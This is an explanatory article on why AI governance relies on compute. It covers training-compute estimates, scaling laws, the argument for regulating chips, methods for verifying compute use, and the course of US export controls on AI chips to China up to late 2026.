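# Why AI governance came to rely on compute

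## What is compute, and how did the word enter policy documents?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. AI governance is the laws, norms and institutions through which people try to steer how AI develops and who gets to use it. Many of its rules measure or restrict compute, so the noun, which began as engineers' jargon, is now an ordinary term in the field. The United States requires a license to export the most powerful data-center AI chips to China and some other countries. Officials and legislators in the United States and Europe have also written compute thresholds, which are amounts of calculation above which a rule applies to an AI model or the company that trained it.

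Compute can mean hardware, as when a company cannot get enough compute, or an amount of calculation, as when researchers ask how much compute went into a model. Export licenses deal with compute in the first sense and thresholds in the second. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) separate the two in a footnote to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which became the best-known case for regulating compute. They point out that a count of operations can decide which models fall under a rule even if the rule has nothing to do with chips. Facts about the chips, such as their number and speed, show which owners could train a model of a given size.

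A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed, so FLOP and FLOP/s differ in the same way as miles and miles per hour. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early attempt to chart the compute behind well-known AI systems, used a unit called the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 10^20 operations in all. OpenAI compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time to give an amount.

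AI models use compute at two stages. In training, a model processes a large amount of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. In inference, the trained model answers questions or carries out tasks. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but users request a great many answers, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that most AI compute goes to inference. The estimates they cite, from around 2021, range from 60% of machine-learning energy use at Google to 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business.

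Machine learning needs algorithms and data as well as compute. Ben Buchanan (2020) wrote in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the three inputs the AI triad. Sastry and colleagues add the people who produce all three and run the training. The inputs can partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm can achieve more with the same chips, and Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, described techniques that use computing power in place of data, such as having a game-playing program practice against itself.

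### Counting the operations in a training run

For language models, researchers use a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic inside the model. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how far each parameter contributed to the error, costs about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

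6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta published the same figure. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token for this model. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have to process about 47 trillion tokens for its users before inference had used as much compute as training.

The estimate leaves out some smaller terms and needs adjusting for models that use only part of their parameters on each token. It also covers a single run, not the experiments that came before it. Someone who doesn't know the parameter and token counts can instead multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. OpenAI used both methods on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI in 2012. AlexNet's creators trained it for five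 to six days on two graphics cards. The hardware method, assuming the cards reached a third of their rated speed, gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and counting the operations directly gave 0.0054. Both figures are about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 80 million times as much.

Such close agreement is lucky. OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value. An error of that size matters little on a graph that spans many powers of ten, but it could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, examined the same two methods for use under EU law. It found that complex model designs make compute harder to estimate, and it called for standard methods.

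The hardware route can also be used to calculate how long a run of a given size takes. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Suppose a developer has 20,000 of them, as many as Amazon put into one announced supercomputer. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size would draw more than 25 megawatts. If the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, the cluster delivers 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, it takes about 14 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and about 145 days to reach 10^26, the threshold in the American executive order of 2023.

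A developer can do more calculation by training for longer, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. That would cap the 20,000-chip cluster at roughly 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer who wanted more would need more chips. The two senses of compute are linked because limiting the hardware also loosely limits the amount of calculation that can go into a model. That limit rises quickly, though. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it worked on one model at the same 40% utilization, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in under two days.

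### Scaling laws and the growth of training compute

Developers pay for runs of this size because of scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured between the resources that go into a model and its performance. The usual yardstick is loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token. Loss falls as a power of training compute:

L ≈ k × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. In the 2020 measurements at OpenAI that made the term standard, α was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. The gain was modest, but its regularity made it attractive, because a company could train small models, draw the curve, and predict the loss of a model it had not yet trained.

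The curve holds only if developers divide compute sensibly between model size and data. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion. By the formula above, a hundred times the compute should therefore go to a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. Their results changed the shape of the earlier curves but not, as Sastry and colleagues note, the general conclusion that increasing scale improves performance.

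Scaling laws predict a model's loss better than they predict what the model can do. Loss falls smoothly as compute increases, while performance on a particular task, such as arithmetic, can stay near zero and then jump. Some researchers attribute the jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Others reply that practical uses often require a fully correct answer, and that nobody has found a smoother measure that reliably predicts when a model will produce one. The laws also hold only for a given algorithm, and a better algorithm reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

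In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to report that the compute used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. That is about 28 doublings, or one roughly every five and a half months. The amount of computing a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years, so it grew by a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over the same period. Most of the growth in training compute therefore came from developers spending more money on chips and running them together. The 350 million figure is somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI chose the recent "notable" systems partly by judgment, but no plausible change to the list would make the growth ordinary.

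OpenAI's first count had shown even faster growth, of more than 300,000 times since 2012, with a doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI presented this as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel objected that the same data could easily support the opposite reading. His objection has some force, because if each advance needs many times more calculation than the last, progress is expensive and may slow when spending does. OpenAI's own appendix gives another reason for caution. A chart of the largest training runs would miss the Transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all later language models adopted, because training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, only about fifteen times as much as AlexNet.

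Developers have so far kept finding the money for larger training runs. Epoch AI's November 2026 update finds that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

### From jargon to official text

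Two publications in 2018 brought the subject to people outside engineering. Hwang's paper, published in March, is about hardware, which Hwang called "one tangible point of control" for policy. It usually uses the term "computational power" and mentions "compute" only in passing, as in a remark about large companies' "endowments of compute and expertise." OpenAI's post, published in May, has "compute" in its title and uses it to mean an amount of calculation. OpenAI also gave the reason for focusing on compute that later mattered most to regulators, which is that compute is "unusually quantifiable" while data and algorithms are hard to track.

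Writing for officials kept the older term, "computing power," for years. Buchanan, who later worked in the Biden White House (ChinaTalk, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*), used it throughout his 2020 definition of the triad. When BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later introduced the same paper to its listeners, it gave the three inputs as "algorithms, data, and compute." In March 2023 the British government published *The Future of Compute*, an independent review of the supercomputers and other computing capacity that the country's researchers and companies would need. Sastry and colleagues still put "compute" in quotation marks and explained it in the first line of their abstract in February 2024. In July 2025 the White House used "AI compute" in a heading of its AI Action Plan, above a passage on enforcing export controls.

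Legal drafters were slower to adopt the word "compute." The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. It also used "computing power" for what a cluster of machines has available, so the phrase covered both the calculation and the hardware. The drafters called a cluster's speed "computing capacity" in one paragraph and "compute capacity" in a nearly identical one shortly after, apparently using the jargon by accident. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

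The EU AI Act's wording is more exact. In the European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to July 2026, the threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training," which can only mean calculation. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) are less clear because they use "computational resources," which could also mean chips.

Both texts define a floating-point operation, and the definition in the European Commission's text of Article 3 matches the American one word for word, which suggests that the European drafters borrowed it. The definition covers any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. This is broader than the additions and multiplications behind the factor of 6, because an assignment only stores a value. The American order counted "integer or floating-point operations," while the European threshold counts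 only floating-point operations. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that most training used floating-point numbers but that integer formats, which run faster, might become practical. On a literal reading, a training run in integer arithmetic would have counted toward the American threshold but would not count toward the European one.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities." When the Commission judges a model individually, an annex to the Act lets it fall back on rougher indicators of computation: the estimated cost of the training, the time it took, or the energy it consumed.

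## Why regulate compute rather than data, algorithms or people?

The fullest argument for regulating compute is a paper that Sastry and colleagues published in February 2024. Five of its 19 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and four listed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford. The authors argue that compute matters a great deal to the most capable models, and that governments can observe and control it more easily than the other inputs to AI. They conclude that if governments have good reason to control what goes into AI, compute is the input to start with. They prescribe no particular policy and say they differ significantly on which policies would be desirable.

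### The importance of compute

Sastry and colleagues base the first premise partly on scaling laws and partly on the history of the field. They cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who observed that hand-coded knowledge brought short-term gains, while breakthroughs came more often from simple methods that could use more computing power. They also look at who gets to build large models. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had plenty of compute or had large grants from organizations that did. In early 2024, even companies with budgets in the billions were waiting months or years for large orders of chips.

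A rule on chips or training takes effect before anyone uses the model, whereas most product regulation restricts harmful uses or makes manufacturers pay for damage. Sastry and colleagues expect AI to need restrictions on use and liability too, but argue that these would not be enough for the worst risks. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively few chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy of a model that someone had stolen or released. One use can also do harm far beyond the place where it happens, as when somebody designs a pathogen with a model's help and then shares the design. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, because if liability and rules on use could deal with AI, there would be little reason to control any input, however easy compute is to control.

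### Compute beside the other inputs

The second premise rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable (outsiders can notice it), excludable (its holder can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the trained model itself, on the same properties by their own judgment.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
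|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

### Detectability

An AI data center needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide, while a dataset or an algorithm gives off no such signal. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws 25.5 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest by power that Epoch AI knows of, draws 1,037 megawatts, about 40 times as much. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power draw for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

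Epoch AI's work is a good test of this property because its researchers look for data centers from the outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how they use news reports, building permits and satellite images. In the images, they distinguish a data center from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count and measure the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much power the site can use. At a Google site in Omaha, this gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's data center database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The world total is uncertain because Epoch AI takes it from its database of chip sales, which, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million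 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes, rests on financial reports and analyst estimates.

If one research group can find roughly half of the world's AI compute from mostly public sources, a government with inspectors and intelligence satellites could presumably find more. The method also works in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. But most sites in the database are in the United States, where many local governments put permits online, and Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts. The 25-megawatt cluster that Sastry and colleagues used as their example would fall below that size.

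Finding a building is also much easier than finding out what happens inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from April to June still showed work on the foundations. Satellite images could therefore suggest that the claim was premature, but they could not show which chips a building held or what those chips were doing. Epoch AI often can't establish even who is using a site, because cloud companies keep many rental deals secret. A regulator relying on outside evidence can therefore learn that a site could be used to train a large model, but not whether it is being used that way. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that training spread over many sites would be even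 harder to detect.

### Excludability and the supply chain

While one customer is using a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off, in the simplest case by unplugging it. Published data and algorithms have neither feature. Anyone who has downloaded a paper can easily copy it, even after the website has taken it down. Intellectual property law and contracts give some control, but less across borders. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

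However, the power to exclude others from using a chip belongs to its holder, who is seldom a government. A government can refuse to license a sale, but after a sale it has to act through the new owner, who may be in another country. Excludability also applies only to the chips, not to the models trained on them. A trained model is a file, and people who obtain it can run it on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it.

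The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, matters because refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor is unlikely to appear quickly. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors. Training data, by contrast, comes from all over the internet.

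Sastry and colleagues warn that this concentration could change. Their Nvidia figure also leaves out AI chips other than graphics processors, such as those Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. A separate Chinese supply chain could weaken the argument more, and American export controls give China a stronger reason to build one. China is still far behind, though. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of the necessary high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

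### Quantifiability, and two kinds of measurement

A regulator can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. People are much harder to measure. Citation counts, a common yardstick for scientists, depend on the field and favor older researchers. Privacy and freedom of association also limit how far a state may monitor researchers or tell them what to work on, so it influences them mostly through visas and funding for education and research.

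The distinction that Sastry and colleagues draw between chips and training compute matters most here, because a regulator can withhold chips but not compute that has already been used. If a government knows that a company has 20,000 H100s, it can stop the company from buying more or order a cloud provider to cut off its access. Measuring a model's training compute only lets the government classify the model, so that it can, for example, require the developer of a model that took 10^26 FLOP to run tests or file reports.

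Export controls therefore draw on all four properties, while a compute threshold needs only quantifiability and the link between compute and capability in the first premise. A FLOP threshold would make as much sense if a thousand companies made AI chips. Detectability and a short list of suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML, could help officials check that developers were complying, but they are no reason to sort models by compute.

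### Checking reported compute

Sastry and colleagues write that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified." This is roughly right for hardware, although even counting chips may require an inspection. It is too optimistic for training compute, and their own appendix lists trustworthy verification of compute use as an open research problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* nevertheless counts it as an advantage of training compute that regulators can verify it after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them. Both papers can be right, because an auditor with full access to a developer's records could probably reconstruct the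 figure, even though no regulator had set up a system for doing so.

Even an honest report may not match what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of recomputation, in which chips repeat some operations during training to save memory. A company might report 10^25 FLOP for a run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who compared the report with the chips' activity would have to work out whether recomputation explained the difference.

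The same work describes a check called compute accounting. The operator of a data center declares what its chips have been doing, and inspectors test the declarations, partly by rerunning some of the computations. They then compare the verified total with the most the chips could have done in that time. If the two nearly match, too little capacity remains for a secret training run. Inspectors would therefore have to check ordinary work as well as training, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes inference and non-AI computing among the uses they might need to verify. It proposes that operators prove their claims with technology that hides secrets, such as a model's weights (its learned parameters), from the inspectors.

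Some of the tools for tracking compute use already exist. Ansari points out that cloud providers keep billing records of which chips a customer used and for how long. Software that monitors signals such as power use and network traffic has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who are trying to evade detection. A chip that kept a secure count of its own operations would provide stronger evidence. Nvidia's H100 has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that developing secure versions would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

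### What governments could do with these properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute could strengthen three capacities of government: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. One proposal is an international registry that would give every AI chip a unique identifier and require makers and resellers to report each transfer, so that auditors could trace missing chips. The registry would show who owned the chips, but not how the owners used them.

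Allocation means influencing who gets to build which systems. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, gives academics access to compute they could not otherwise afford. Governments could also slow the whole field by buying up new chips and releasing them gradually. Sastry and colleagues describe control over the pace of an entire technical field as a sweeping power that society rarely gives policymakers.

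Enforcement means preventing violations or responding to them. For example, chipmakers could design AI chips that exchange data at full speed only within a small approved group, which would make it hard to assemble the huge clusters that frontier training requires. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) acknowledged that no such chips existed, though companies might be able to develop them. Ansari found that, among 20 proposed hardware mechanisms, the ones an international treaty would need most were also the least mature.

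### The comparison with uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment. Mining and processing turn ore into a powder called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that may fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor both. Nuclear inspectors pay special attention to enrichment capacity because it determines a country's breakout time, the shortest time in which it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Calculating breakout time is much like calculating how long a cluster needs to reach 10^26 FLOP.

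Compute looks easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, the number of manufacturers. Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59, according to a summary by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The comparison is loose in other ways, as the summary acknowledges. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes material, in this case data. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with radiation monitors. The nuclear rules also took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises, and the result is a patchwork.

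The most serious difference between compute and enriched uranium is that someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training run, and with it every control on the chips that the run required, while someone who obtains the design of a nuclear weapon still needs the uranium. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity and that governments should act before the weights of highly capable models are widely available.

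### Risks and guardrails

Heim and colleagues wrote that "some things are better ungoverned," and Sastry and colleagues devote much of their paper to how compute governance could go wrong. Records of who is computing what could expose private information and trade secrets, and a regulator that collected them would attract spies. Control over large amounts of compute is also political power, which an authoritarian government could use to entrench itself. Companies might try to turn the rules to their own advantage, and a licensing system could protect established developers such as OpenAI from new competitors.

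Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. The first is to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. In 2022, data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a narrow rule would spare nearly everyone. They add that renting enough compute for a model of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, far beyond the means of an individual or a university laboratory. Their footnote bases that figure on GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 operations. At the same prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, which strengthens their point.

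The second guardrail is to protect privacy through technical means, such as a check that shows the regulator only whether a computation followed the rules. The third is to keep compute controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterward, and to handle the rest with ordinary penalties. Governments should also review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. The law should limit what regulators may demand and give people ways to challenge them, such as judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

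These measures mainly address overreach. They do little about dangerous models that need little compute, which the first guardrail deliberately exempts. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of GPT-4's total. A harmful model of that size would escape controls aimed at large clusters, and a rule broad enough to catch it would also catch much harmless research. Sastry and colleagues say such models require other policies. They also expect better algorithms and cheaper chips to make more capabilities possible on exempt hardware each year. They propose that those with the most compute use their head start to build defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats before those capabilities spread.

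## How do export controls restrict compute, and what have they achieved?

American controls on AI chips date from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued a rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines. The rule requires licenses rather than banning exports outright, so its effect depends on how officials treat applications. For AI chips going to China, it set a presumption of denial, meaning officials would normally refuse.

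The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was to keep advanced computing out of China's weapons programs, intelligence work and surveillance. The chip controls also apply to civilian buyers because, according to the bureau, China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries makes it hard to tell what a given product is for. The rule also covers chips that factories abroad make with American technology. Without that provision, it would miss most AI chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

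### The definition of a controlled chip

Under the 2022 rule, a chip had to meet two tests before an exporter needed a license. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of speed that BIS later named total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying the speed by the bit length makes the two comparable. In BIS's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800. The formula in the legal text is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of steps, in trillions per second, in which a chip multiplies two numbers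 and adds a third. It is doubled because manufacturers count each step as two operations. If a chip's scores differ between formats, the highest one counts. Exporters must leave out the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse data, in which the chip can skip many zeros.

Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both tests for requiring a license. Nvidia then released the A800 for China, with the same processor and therefore the same score, but with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Those links were too slow to meet the transfer test, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without a license. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the H100.

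The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tested the links between chips because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the processors waiting. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips communicate less, or calculate while they wait. In a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, released on October 17, 2023, BIS said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." The new rule removed the transfer test, as the National Law Review noted, and a score of 4,800 became enough by itself for a chip to be controlled. Exporting the A800 and H800 now required a license.

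If the only threshold were a score of 4,800, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many smaller chips. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called such methods "chiplet workarounds." BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters (counting only parts made with modern, non-planar transistors). A data-center chip that scores 1,600 or more needs a license if its density is at least 5.92. The A100 measures about 826 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 6.0. If a designer split it into three equal chips, each would score 1,664 at the same density and would still need a license. Four equal chips would score 1,248 each and would not need one, but the buyer would have four times as many chips to connect.

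The 2023 rule also created a lower tier for weaker data-center chips, which exporters could ship to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. This tier started at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 148 × 16 = 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside the lower tier as well.

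| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Meets 2022 definition | Meets 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

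The formula measures arithmetic but leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but larger and faster memory, so it is good for running models though poor for training them. The rule, which BIS wrote with training in mind, allowed exports of the H20 even though most AI compute goes to inference.

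### The AI Diffusion rule and the reversals on H20 and H200 sales

The Biden administration issued its last and broadest chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes three parts: wider controls on chips, security requirements for storing them, and controls on model weights. Companies that wanted to build data centers abroad could get general authorizations, subject to quotas and strict security standards.

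The part on weights was new. According to King & Spalding, it required a license to export a model's unpublished weights anywhere in the world if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, since anyone could already download them. The requirement combined the two legal uses of compute, because the amount of computation used in training determined whether the weights were a controlled good. It also covered trained models, which chip controls leave out.

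Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, shortly before the main requirements were due to start, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them and would write a replacement.

Policy on individual chips changed direction just as quickly. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and link speeds, which the 2023 formula left out. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the government taking 25%. The H200's score is nearly seven times the H20's 2,368.

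On January 15, 2026, chips such as the H200 formally moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American buyers, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who the customers are and who could use the chips remotely. The H200 still scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold and still needs a license. The revision changed the likely answer to an application, which a company or a foreign government can't work out from the technical definition. In November 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported documents showing that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies.

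Congress may take some of that discretion away. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were adding three such measures to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last one the sponsors needed to attach the bills. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance, but they were not yet law as of early December.

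### Chips in data centers abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China by buying them for a subsidiary in another country or renting time in someone else's data center outside China. The second rule, in 2023, cited reports of both practices and extended the license requirement to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS only asked cloud providers and others for comments on renting.

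The rule on subsidiaries became unclear when the administration dropped the AI Diffusion rule. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia might have acquired Blackwell chips without the required licenses after May 2025. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the license requirement had applied all along. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces the requirement to the 2023 rule and says it remained fully in force. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of existing data centers keep using their chips until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined the term.

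A BIS rule on renting computing power took effect on November 19, 2026, just over three years after the agency had asked for comments. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes license requirements meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Unlike the earlier rules, which covered who obtained the hardware, this one depends on what the owner lets customers do with it for years afterward. Such a rule can work because the holder of a chip can cut a user off, but only if data-center companies know who their customers are and BIS can check. Enforcement was already difficult for ordinary sales. Nash reported that federal investigators were looking into whether exporters had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department had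 placed restrictions on seven Asian firms.

### Effects on Chinese AI developers

The stated target of the controls was China's military, but there is little public evidence of how much compute the military has. Nearly all the available evidence is about commercial developers, so it only indirectly indicates whether the controls have achieved their stated aim.

The best sign that the controls matter to those developers is how much they came to depend on chips abroad. The Business Times reported that Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. During a six-month delay, the largest training runs would more than double in size at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measures. A rival, Z.AI, might have to postpone its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, from the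 end of 2026 to early 2027 or later. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 also fell, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in November, and Asian data centers began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

This evidence is not very firm. The delays are forecasts from unnamed people, and Moonshot's is for a complete loss of access, which may never happen. The 7% fall in price could have other causes. It is also too early to see the November rule's effect in any finished model.

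Chinese developers were also held back that month because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. GLM-5.5 had already missed a planned November release, and one of the newspaper's sources attributed this partly to the new safeguards. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from both the American government and American companies. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and gives export controls as only one of the causes. The two causes interact because distillation saves compute. A company that can no longer distill needs more chips to reach the same result, and a company short of chips has more reason to distill.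 Nobody has published a way to work out how much each contributes to the delay.

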